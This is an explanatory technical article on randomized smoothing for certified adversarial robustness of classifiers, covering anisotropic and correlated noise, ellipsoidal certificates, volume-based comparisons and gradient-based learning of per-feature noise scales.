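# Learning the noise covariance of a smoothed classifier, and what the learned noise shows about the model

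## What is a smoothed classifier, and what does its noise level control?

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small malicious changes in its input. It takes an ordinary trained model, runs it on many copies of the input with random noise added to each, and returns the class that comes out most often. If that class wins by a large enough margin, the method also produces a certificate, which is a proof, at a stated statistical confidence, that no change to the input smaller than some computed size can alter the answer. Researchers developed the method mostly on images, but it applies to any input that is a list of numbers. Each number is a feature, such as the red value of one pixel or the value in one column of a table.

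### Adversarial perturbations

Malicious changes to an input are called adversarial perturbations. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example for a model f as an altered input x′ that lies within some small distance ε of the original x but for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). In the standard illustration, someone adds noise too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, and the network then classifies the panda as a gibbon. Visible changes can also fool a network, such as a few stickers on a stop sign that a human driver would still recognize.

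One defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. It often works well, but it is hard to know whether it has worked. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack failed, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including those from attacks not yet invented.

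Proofs of this kind are hard to get for large networks. As of 2019, exact verification methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and approximate methods, which need less computation, had not scaled to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing avoids this difficulty because it only requires querying the network, not analyzing its internals.

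### The Gaussian guarantee

Call the ordinary trained model the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise perturbs the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here σ, the noise scale, is the standard deviation of the noise on each feature. The identity matrix I makes the noise isotropic, meaning that it has the same scale on every feature and is independent across features.

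Let p_A be the probability that f returns the top class under the noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with probability p to its left. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class at x + δ for every perturbation δ of Euclidean length less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The certified radius R is the noise scale times the gap, where the gap is half the difference between the two Φ⁻¹ values.

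Suppose f returns "panda" on 90% of noisy copies and "gibbon" on the other 10%, with σ = 0.5. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. Half the gap between them is 1.28, so R ≈ 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.64 could change a single colour value by 0.64, or a hundred values by 0.064 each. That is small compared with the noise, which changes every value by about 0.5.

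The noisy copies form a cloud of points around x. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ, and if δ is short compared with σ, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. The vote can't change much, because it is taken over mostly the same points.

To turn "can't change much" into a number, the proof looks for the worst base classifier compatible with the observed probabilities. A result from hypothesis testing, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies it. With two classes, the worst f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, with everything beyond it going to the other class. An f that returns class A with probability p_A must then have its boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After a shift of length ‖δ‖ toward the boundary, class A keeps a share of

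Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the panda example, a shift of 0.3 leaves "panda" with at least 75% of the vote, and a shift of 0.64 leaves it with exactly half. With more than two classes, the runner-up needs its own flat boundary, and the runner-up's share grows to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). R is the shift length at which the top class and the runner-up have equal shares.

The theorem holds for any f, whether it is a huge network or a lookup table. It is also tight, meaning that no larger ball can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, because for some f with those probabilities, g changes its answer just outside the ball. A particular network may be more robust than this worst case. Cohen and colleagues construct an f for which g never changes its answer, although the radius given by the formula can be arbitrarily close to zero. R is therefore a lower bound on the robustness of g, not of f.

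### Certifying by counting votes

For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. It runs as follows, with the settings that Cohen and colleagues used and most later work copied:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that fails with probability at most α = 0.001. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from the exact binomial distribution.
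4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the candidate class and a radius. Otherwise abstain.

The samples in step 2 have to be fresh. Using the same votes to choose the candidate and estimate its probability would tend to favor a class that got extra votes by chance, so the estimate would be too high.

The procedure assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. The formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower bound used for p_A. The resulting radius is only slightly smaller when one rival takes most of the remaining votes, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical, but the loss is greater when the votes scatter. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, the two-probability formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, whereas the simplified procedure abstains. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this matters most at large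 noise scales, where the votes spread out.

For the same model and share of votes, more samples give a larger radius because they provide stronger evidence about the model. If "panda" gets 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, nearly the ideal 0.64. If it gets 90 votes out of 100, the bound drops to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.38.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. If a class has true probability p, f returns it on all n noisy copies with probability pⁿ. Even when all n copies get the same class, the data therefore cannot rule out, at confidence 1 − α, any p above α^(1/n), so this is the highest lower bound available. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) notes that no input can then get a certified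 radius above about 3.8σ, even if f returns the same class for every input. The limit rises very slowly with more samples. Reaching 4σ takes around 220,000 samples, all assigned the same class, and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million.

Those queries take a lot of compute. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Getting a prediction from g without a radius takes only 100 samples and 0.15 seconds.

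### What more noise buys, and what it costs

In the formula R = σ × gap, the gap also depends on σ, because more noise pushes more copies across a decision boundary and lowers p_A. Doubling σ therefore doesn't double the radius R.

If the classifier is linear and x lies at distance m from the decision boundary, then p_A = Φ(m/σ), and the radius is σ × m/σ = m for every σ. Here σ affects only the largest radius the procedure can report, which is 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5, an input at distance 3 from the boundary can't get a radius above 1.9, and the procedure can't report 3 unless σ exceeds 0.79.

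When the region belonging to a class is bounded, too much noise shrinks the radius and can change the prediction. For example, suppose there is a single feature, class A occupies the interval from −1 to 1, and x is at the center. At σ = 0.1, the ceiling limits the radius to 0.38. The radius is about 0.84 at σ = 0.5 and falls below 0.5 by σ = 1. At σ = 1.5, more than half of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so g no longer returns class A. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the same rise and fall in many dimensions, where the peak gets lower as the dimension grows.

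Real images behave more like the interval than like the flat boundary. Heavy noise destroys the content that distinguishes classes, and a network trained only on clean images classifies poorly even under moderate noise. Practitioners therefore usually train f on images with noise of the same scale as at certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without this step. So although the theorem holds for any f, the radii tend to be useful only when f has been adapted to the noise.

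Researchers report this trade-off with two measures. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the fraction of test inputs for which the procedure returns the correct class and a certified radius at least that large. The class must be correct because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a wrong prediction can be very stable. Average certified radius is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified inputs as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

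Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, tabulated both for the ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues:

| Noise scale σ | Accuracy at radius 0 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.470 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0.720 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% | 0.863 |

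Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 points but makes it possible to certify radii of 2 and 3. The abrupt zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which is a radius of 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.50. No value of σ is best at every radius, so the right choice depends on how large an attack the classifier should withstand.

Better base classifiers have since raised all of these figures. For a fixed σ, the radius grows only if p_A rises, which requires an f that gives steadier answers under noise. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, did this by averaging the outputs of 3 to 10 networks, which raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best single member. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, cleaned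 each noisy image with a diffusion model before classifying it, and trained the classifier on the cleaning errors most likely to mislead it. They reached 74% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 29% at radius 3.0, up from 49% and 12% in 2019. They certified only 100 images, so each one counts for a percentage point, but the improvement is far too large for the small sample to explain. The trade-off remains, with their accuracy on unperturbed images falling from 79% at σ = 0.5 to 68% at σ = 1.0.

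The average certified radius is a convenient single number, but it can be badly misleading. Sun and colleagues consider a test set split evenly between two classes and a useless model that always returns the same class. The model is right on half the inputs, and its vote on those is unanimous. With σ = 1 and 200 samples per input, its average certified radius is 0.913, slightly higher than the 0.909 of a model that is right on every input with p_A = 0.9. With 100 samples, the useless model scores lower.

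Easy inputs dominate the average radius for the same reason. Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1, so raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. The training methods that Sun and colleagues tested all improved the average but did worse than plain noise training on hard inputs. They recommend that researchers stop using the average and report the distribution of p_A instead. A gain in average radius is weak evidence unless it is reported with the full accuracy curve.

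Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) object that using a single σ for all inputs suits some much better than others, since inputs near a decision boundary work best with little noise and those far from it with a lot. Using the covariance σ²I also assumes that every feature should get the same noise. A pixel in the corner of the sky gets as much as a pixel on the panda's face, and a column of ages in years gets as much as a column of incomes in dollars. If f is very sensitive to a few features, σ has to stay small enough for those few, even when all the others could take ten times the noise without changing a vote. The certified region is then a ball, equally wide in every direction even if the model is more sensitive in some directions than others. Gaussian noise can instead have a separate scale σ_i for each feature.

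## What does the certificate guarantee when features get different noise?

With a separate noise scale σ_i for each feature, the certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer at x + δ for every perturbation δ that satisfies

√(δ₁²/σ₁² + … + δ_d²/σ_d²) < r, where r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here d is the number of features, and r is the gap that the isotropic formula multiplies by σ. The left-hand side is the perturbation's rescaled length, which is its length after dividing each feature's change by that feature's noise scale. A feature with ten times the noise scale can change ten times as much for the same rescaled length. If every scale equals σ, the condition reduces to ‖δ‖ < σr, the condition in the isotropic theorem.

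There are two ways to prove this, and both assume that the noise scales are the same at x as at every perturbed input x + δ.

### Proof by rescaling

Anisotropic noise is isotropic noise in different units, so the shortest proof changes the units:

1. Divide each feature by its noise scale to get z_i = x_i/σ_i. In these units the noise has standard deviation 1 on every feature.
2. Define a new base classifier f′ that takes z, multiplies each feature by its noise scale and passes the result to f. On noisy copies of z, f′ votes exactly as f does on noisy copies of x, so p_A and p_B stay the same.
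3. Apply the isotropic theorem to f′ with σ = 1. No perturbation of z shorter than r can change the winner.
4. Convert back. A perturbation δ of x changes z by δ_i/σ_i on each feature, so its length in the new units is the rescaled length.

Step 3 works because the isotropic theorem holds for any base classifier, including f′. The theorem's tightness also carries over because every f corresponds to exactly one f′, so nobody can certify a larger region from p_A and p_B alone.

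Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, prove a general version that allows any invertible matrix in place of the separate scales, and any noise distribution that already has an isotropic certificate. Their Σ multiplies the noise, so its diagonal holds σ_i, not σ_i². Their proof for noise chosen separately for each input mistakenly multiplies x itself by the scales, along with the noise. Starting from x_i/σ_i, as in step 1, fixes this.

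The noise can also have a nonzero mean μ, which shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) points out that μ doesn't appear in the radius formula. This is because f applied to shifted inputs is another base classifier. A shift can still enlarge the region by raising p_A, for example by moving the noisy copies of a borderline input toward the middle of its class.

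### Proof by bounding the rate of change

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, reach the same condition by asking how fast the class probabilities can change as x moves. They use soft smoothing, which averages the base classifier's probability for each class over the noise instead of counting votes. Write g_Σ(x) for the average probability of one class. Their central result is that Φ⁻¹(g_Σ(x)) is 1-Lipschitz in the norm set by Σ. This means that between x and x + δ it changes by at most

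‖δ‖_Σ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

which for a diagonal Σ is the rescaled length.

To see why, suppose x moves in some direction at a speed of one rescaled unit. Let s be the component of the noise in that direction, also in rescaled units, so that s is a standard normal variable. Then g_Σ changes at a rate equal to the average of f·s over the noise. If f averages p, this rate is highest when f equals 1 on the noisy copies furthest ahead, those with s above −Φ⁻¹(p), and 0 on the rest. This maximum rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. Taking Φ⁻¹ of g_Σ multiplies the rate by 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so Φ⁻¹(g_Σ) changes at a rate of at most 1. Adding up this rate along the line from x to x + δ gives the bound.

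Moving the input by δ lowers Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability by at most ‖δ‖_Σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The top class therefore stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖_Σ < Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which is equivalent to ‖δ‖_Σ < r.

The worst case is a flat decision boundary, as in the Neyman–Pearson argument, so the two proofs give the same region. Rescaling is quicker and carries over every existing isotropic certificate without new work. The Lipschitz proof uses averaged probabilities, which have useful gradients, unlike vote counts. It also works for noise that has no isotropic certificate to start from, because a bound on the rate of change is enough to give a certificate. That certificate can be weak. For noise drawn from a mixture of several Gaussians, Eiras and colleagues get a limit of (p_A − p_B)/√(2π) on a similar rescaled length. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B =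 0.1, the limit is 0.32, compared with 1.28 for a single Gaussian.

### The ellipsoid and its size

The ellipsoid's semi-axis along feature i is rσ_i, which is the largest certified change when no other feature changes.

Suppose two features have noise scales 0.25 and 1, with p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. The gap is 1.28, so the certified ellipse has semi-axes 0.32 and 1.28. Isotropic noise with σ = 0.5 and the same p_A would certify a circle of radius 0.64. The two regions have the same area, about 1.29, because 0.32 × 1.28 = 0.64². But only the circle includes a change of 0.5 in the first feature, and only the ellipse includes a change of 1.2 in the second. If an attacker can choose any direction, the ellipse guarantees protection only against changes smaller than 0.32, half the circle's radius.

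The certificate also limits the combined change across features. A change of 0.3 in the first feature or 0.9 in the second is certified on its own, but making both changes together is not, because their rescaled lengths of 1.2 and 0.9 combine to 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1.28.

Certifying an input works as before, except that the noisy copies come from the new distribution. With 100,000 samples, the gap can't exceed about 3.8, so the semi-axis along feature i can't exceed about 3.8σ_i.

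Researchers summarize the size of the ellipsoid in two ways. One is the certified radius, the radius of the largest ball inside it, which is r·min σ_i. The other is its volume,

V = π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1) · r^d · σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Volumes in thousands of dimensions are awkward numbers, so Eiras and colleagues convert them to a proxy radius,

R̃ = r · (σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(1/d).

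The gap times the geometric mean of the noise scales equals the radius of a ball with the same volume as the certified region. In the example, it is 0.64 for both regions. Hong and colleagues call this quantity ALM and describe it as an auxiliary measure of size, not a formal guarantee. It is never smaller than the certified radius, and equals it only when all the noise scales are equal.

Hong and Hong state their theorem only in terms of the ball, which leaves out most of the benefit of unequal noise. Anisotropic noise amounts to isotropic noise at the smallest scale plus extra noise on the other features. The ball is therefore larger than the one from isotropic noise at that scale only if the extra noise raises the gap. It never does when the decision boundary is flat, but it might with a real network if the extra noise averages out irregularities in the boundary.

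The ball also depends on the units of measurement. If a table has a noise scale of 2 years on age and 3,000 dollars on income, and the gap is 1.28, the ellipsoid covers changes of up to 2.6 years or 3,800 dollars. The largest ball inside it has radius 2.6, so it covers an income change of only 2.6 dollars. Measuring age in months would raise that to 31 dollars, even though the model would be the same. For data like this, only the ellipsoid is a meaningful form of the certificate.

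### Other kinds of noise

Gaussian noise suits attacks measured by Euclidean length. Another common measure is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all features. To certify against ℓ1 perturbations, Eiras and colleagues draw uniform noise for each feature i from the interval between −λ_i and λ_i.

The proof again bounds a rate of change. If x_i increases by a tiny step, the interval of noisy values for feature i loses a sliver at the bottom and gains one at the top. Each sliver is a fraction step/(2λ_i) of the interval, and f lies between 0 and 1, so the class probability changes by at most that fraction. Summing over features, the top class stays ahead as long as

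|δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δ_d|/λ_d < p_A − p_B.

This region is a generalized cross-polytope, which is a stretched diamond in two dimensions and a stretched octahedron in three. Its corners lie along the feature axes at distance λ_i(p_A − p_B) from x. With half-widths 0.25 and 1 and the same probabilities as before, the corners are 0.2 and 0.8 from x. The corners on axis i can't be further than λ_i from x, even if every noisy copy gets the same class. The region's volume is (2(p_A − p_B))^d · λ₁λ₂⋯λ_d / d!, and the proxy radius is (p_A − p_B) times the geometric mean of the half-widths.

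Hong and colleagues list the conditions for several other noise distributions. In each case the formula is the isotropic one, with rescaled changes in place of the original ones. The table gives four of them for two classes, where p_B = 1 − p_A:

| Noise | Quantity that must stay below the limit | Limit | Limit at p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Euclidean length of the rescaled changes | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | 1.28 |
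| Gaussian | Largest single rescaled change | Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√d | 0.023 for d = 3,072 |
| Laplace | Sum of the rescaled changes | −ln(2(1 − p_A)) | 1.61 |
| Uniform | Sum of the rescaled changes | 2p_A − 1 | 0.80 |

The limits can't be compared across distributions, because the scale is a standard deviation for Gaussian noise, a half-width for uniform noise and a mean absolute deviation for Laplace noise. The values in the second row are small because an attacker who can change all 3,072 features can make a large perturbation from tiny changes to each.

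Some systems change the noise distribution in a less obvious way, by discarding some of the noisy copies before counting votes. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that this can invalidate the certificate. If a system discards nine copies in ten and "panda" gets 90% of the remaining votes, only 9% of all the noisy copies were both retained and classified as "panda". The theorem applies to the 9% but not to the 90%, because the 90% is a share of the retained copies, and the fraction of copies retained changes as x moves.

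They study isotropic noise, and nothing in their results alters the ellipsoid for a system that counts every copy. They also prove that the usual formula survives if the retained copies form a convex set, as when a system discards images with pixel values outside the valid range. Rescaling the features keeps a convex set convex, so this holds for anisotropic noise too. Discarding copies on which the model is unsure is riskier. Khilji and colleagues tested a released image classifier that kept only copies with confidence above 0.9, and for 12 of 128 images they found a label change inside the supposedly certified radius. The remedy is to include the discarded copies in the total. At radius 0.5, this lowered the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified from an invalid 60% to a valid 32%, less than the 39% that the same model got with no filter. (CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs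 with 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so 3,072 features.)

### Correlated noise

A diagonal covariance matrix can stretch the ellipsoid only along the feature axes. Suppose a classifier's output depends only on the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels. Brightening both by the same amount doesn't change the output, so any amount of noise could be added in that direction. Independent noise still has to be limited, because noise on either pixel alone changes the difference. If the noise on the two pixels is strongly positively correlated, it mostly brightens or darkens them together, and the ellipsoid becomes long in the direction that doesn't affect the output.

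Both proofs cover this case. With a full covariance matrix Σ, the condition is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < r. The ellipsoid's axes point along the eigenvectors of Σ, and the semi-axis for an eigenvalue λ has length r√λ.

Such a matrix has d² entries. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 features, that is 22.7 billion numbers, or about 91 gigabytes at four bytes each, compared with 0.6 megabytes for a diagonal matrix. Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *RANCER*, managed it on CIFAR-10, where each matrix takes 38 megabytes. To avoid learning the whole matrix they fixed the axes in advance, using the eigenvectors of the loss function's second-derivative matrix at each image, and learned only the scale along each axis. Even so, they had to process 4 images at a time, where ANCER had used 128, and certification took 19.1 seconds per image against 7.65. Their method needs a separate matrix for every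 image it certifies. (Their printed condition omits the rotation. The scales apply to the perturbation's components along the new axes, not to its original features.)

Hong and colleagues suggest matrices that take less computation, such as low-rank or block-diagonal ones, though they use diagonal ones themselves. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) takes a related shortcut by projecting each CIFAR-10 image onto the 450 directions in which the training images vary most and adding noise only within those. The classifier never receives the other 2,622 directions, so a perturbation along them can be of any size without changing the prediction. The certified region is a cylinder, round in 450 dimensions and unbounded in the rest. The method uses the same matrix of 1.4 million numbers for every image.

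### When is one certificate better than another?

Two balls around the same input x are easy to compare because the larger contains the smaller. Eiras and colleagues extend this comparison to regions of other shapes by calling one certificate superior to another if both classifiers predict the same class at x and the first certificate's region strictly contains the second's.

An ellipsoid with semi-axes rσ_i contains a ball of radius R exactly when its shortest semi-axis, r·min σ_i, is at least R. For example, suppose a classifier ignores the second of two features, and isotropic noise with σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.64. Raising the second feature's noise scale to 5 doesn't change any of the classifier's votes. The semi-axes become 0.64 and 6.4, so the new certificate contains the old ball and is superior to the old certificate.

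For many pairs of certificates, neither region contains the other. An example is the ellipse with semi-axes 0.32 and 1.28 and the circle of radius 0.64. With 3,072 features, one axis-aligned ellipsoid contains another only if none of its semi-axes is shorter, so neither contains the other if one is shorter along a single axis and longer along the rest.

We can always compare certified regions by volume, but the result is hard to interpret in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, Eiras and colleagues report an average proxy radius of 1.772 for anisotropic noise, which is 1.59 times the 1.117 they report for isotropic noise with a scale chosen for each image. For a single image with 3,072 features, the same increase would multiply the volume by 1.59^3072, which is more than 10^600. On ImageNet, a similar increase would multiply it by about 10^30,900. These exponents are so large mainly because the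 images have so many features.

Pfrommer and colleagues argue that volume is the natural measure for regions that aren't balls, and report that their median certified volume on CIFAR-10 beats ANCER's by 706 orders of magnitude. Converting their volumes to proxy radii makes them easier to read:

| Method | Median certified volume | Equivalent proxy radius |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | 10^−4377 | 0.51 |
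| ANCER | 10^−3881 | 0.73 |
| Projection | 10^−3175 | 1.24 |

The difference of 706 orders of magnitude in volume amounts to a factor of 1.7 in proxy radius. That is a solid improvement, especially as the ANCER figure is an upper bound that treats each image's noise as if it applied everywhere. The volumes are all tiny because a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions has a volume of only about 10^−3465.

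Better evidence for their method comes from an attack they ran on an ordinary network trained with noise. They confined the attack to directions that account for only 1% of the variation in the training images. With roughly four times the allowance per pixel, it succeeded about as often as an unrestricted attack. This shows, as the volume alone could not, that a real attacker could use at least some of the directions along which the cylinder is unbounded.

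Volume can also include inputs that aren't valid images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a semi-axis of 5 on one pixel counts in full, although two valid images can differ by at most 1 in that pixel. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid this by counting only the part of their cylinder inside the cube of valid images.

The biggest drawback of measuring the certificate by volume is that a region can have a large volume even if it is narrow in a few directions. In their ImageNet experiments with uniform noise, Eiras and colleagues raised the average proxy radius, which is based on volume, from 0.729 to 1.513. The average radius of the largest ℓ1 ball inside the region, which is the guarantee against an attacker free to choose any direction, only rose from 0.729 to 0.730.

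If 3,072 features have equal noise scales and one of those scales is cut to a hundredth of its value, the certified radius falls by a factor of 100 while the proxy radius falls by only 0.15%, assuming the votes stay the same. Raising p_A from 0.9 to 0.9004 would more than offset the drop in the proxy radius.

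## How is a certificate turned into something gradient ascent can maximise?

Choosing 3,072 noise scales by hand is not feasible, so gradient ascent adjusts them all together. It computes how the size of the certified region changes with each scale, moves every scale a small step in the direction that enlarges the region, and repeats. This works only if the size of the region has useful derivatives, which a certificate based on counting votes does not provide.

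Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the class "panda". If we keep the same random draws and raise one noise scale very slightly, almost certainly no copy crosses a decision boundary, and the count stays at 90,000. The estimated probability is therefore a step function of the noise scales, with zero derivative almost everywhere and a jump of 1/100,000 wherever a copy enters or leaves the class "panda". The lower confidence bound depends only on the count, so it is a step function too. Zhai and colleagues point out that the sampled estimate is not differentiable even though the exact probability is.

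Comparing the vote counts at two clearly different noise scales doesn't help much. For a flat decision boundary that depends equally on 3,072 features, with p_A = 0.9, raising one feature's noise scale by 10% lowers p_A by less than 0.00001, while the sampling error on 100,000 votes is about 0.001. Each feature would also need its own comparison.

### Soft smoothing

Zhai and colleagues replace the votes with probabilities that the network computes anyway. A classification network gives each class c a score u_c, and a final softmax layer converts the scores to probabilities:

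f_c = exp(βu_c) / Σ_k exp(βu_k).

Soft smoothing averages f_c over the noisy copies. When a copy moves toward a decision boundary, its probability for "panda" might fall from 0.97 to 0.95, which lowers the average slightly. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score. As β grows, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the average approaches the share of votes for class c.

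The soft-smoothed classifier has its own certificate, with the same radius formula. But an average of probabilities isn't a count, so the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply, and Zhai and colleagues use more general bounds. One of these, the Hoeffding bound, gives at most 0.994 from 100,000 copies, even if the model gives the class probability 1 on every copy. That limits the radius to 2.5σ, compared with 3.8σ for hard votes. So it makes sense to optimise with soft smoothing and certify with hard votes.

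A second obstacle is that Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 0 and 1. Its derivative is 2.5 at p = 0.5, 38 at 0.99 and about 2,500 at 0.9999, so a few inputs classified with very high confidence can produce very large gradients. Zhai and colleagues avoid this with a hinge loss, which stops changing once an input's radius is large enough. In their experiments, the cutoff corresponds to a gap of 4, just above 3.8, the largest gap that 100,000 votes can certify.

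They hold the noise fixed and train the network's weights, but their results show that raising the soft radius also raises the hard one. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, their training raised the average certified radius, measured with the usual hard-vote procedure, from 0.720 to 0.831. Certified accuracy rose from 57% to 64% at radius 0 and from 37% to 43% at radius 1.0, so the gain didn't come only from easy inputs.

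### Tuning a single noise scale

To adjust the noise, gradient ascent also needs derivatives with respect to the noise scales σ. These scales determine the distribution from which the noisy copies are drawn, and backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's derivatives, can't differentiate through a random draw. The reparameterisation trick avoids this problem by drawing ε from a fixed distribution, N(0, I), and forming each noisy copy as x + σ⊙ε, where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. The scales are then ordinary multipliers, so one backward pass gives the derivatives with respect to all of them.

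Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, used the trick to choose one isotropic scale for each input. Their paper, first posted in 2020, is the direct ancestor of ANCER. Starting from the scale used in training, each step works as follows:

1. Draw n noise vectors and average the class probabilities over the n noisy copies.
2. Compute R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(top average) − Φ⁻¹(second average)).
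3. Replace σ by σ + α·∂R/∂σ, with α = 0.0001.

To keep Φ⁻¹ bounded, their code clamps the averages to between 0.02 and 0.98. A clamped value is constant, so its gradient is zero. When the network is confident, the gap stays at 2.05 and R = 2.05σ, so gradient ascent keeps increasing σ until the top average falls below 0.98. The classifier's behaviour affects the gradient only after that point.

For a linear classifier this is harmless. If the input is at distance m from the boundary, the clamped objective rises until σ = m/2.05 and is flat afterwards, while the true radius is m at every σ. But the ascent can be slow. At a gradient of 2.05, each step adds only about 0.0002 to σ. In one of Alfarra and colleagues' examples, σ rises from 0.25 to 0.423, which would take more than 800 steps at that rate. They also found that certified accuracy kept improving with more steps, so the final σ depends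 partly on when the ascent stops.

In most of the paper's experiments n is 1, which changes the objective. Suppose the network is almost certain of "panda" on 90% of noisy copies and almost certain of "gibbon" on the rest. The true gap is about 1.28. But the algorithm picks the top class afresh at every step, so with a single copy it computes a gap of 2.05 every time, whichever class wins. The objective therefore rewards confidence on individual copies instead of agreement between them. The paper's formula, unlike its algorithm, fixes the class in advance, which avoids part of this problem.

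The method still worked in practice, probably because networks trained with noise become less confident as the noise grows. For networks trained with plain noise, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. Using the optimised scales in training as well raised the figures to 50.4% and 58.4%. Some of the gain may come from selection, since Alfarra and colleagues report the best result over several numbers of steps, and the baseline has no such setting to vary.

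### The gradient for each feature

With a separate scale for each of d features, a natural objective is the proxy radius, the gap times the geometric mean of the scales. Its logarithm is easier to differentiate and has the same maximum:

log R̃ = log r + (1/d) Σ_i log σ_i,

∂(log R̃)/∂σ_i = (1/r)·∂r/∂σ_i + 1/(dσ_i).

The last term is always positive, so it increases the noise on feature i. The first term is negative if more noise there narrows the gap, and the scale stops changing when the two terms cancel.

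To find ∂r/∂σ_i, write g for the smoothed probability of one class, so that g(x) = E[f(x + σ⊙ε)]. With two classes, r = Φ⁻¹(g) for the top class, and

∂r/∂σ_i = (∂g/∂σ_i) / φ(Φ⁻¹(g)),

where φ is the standard normal density. With more classes, r changes at half the difference between this expression for the top class and the same expression for the runner-up.

The derivative ∂g/∂σ_i can be written in three equivalent ways:

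| Form | Expression for ∂g/∂σ_i | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Reparameterised | E[ε_i · ∂_i f(x + σ⊙ε)] | f must be differentiable |
| Score-function | E[f(x + σ⊙ε) · (ε_i² − 1)/σ_i] | None; works for hard votes |
| Curvature | σ_i · ∂²g/∂x_i² | None; g is smooth even if f isn't |

The reparameterised form follows from the chain rule, since σ_i enters f only through σ_iε_i, the displacement of feature i. The score-function form differentiates the noise density instead of f. The derivative of the log density with respect to σ_i is (ε_i² − 1)/σ_i, which gives positive weight to votes from copies where feature i moved by more than one standard deviation and negative weight to the others. If "panda" loses votes mainly when feature i moves a long way, the derivative of its vote share with respect to σ_i is negative.

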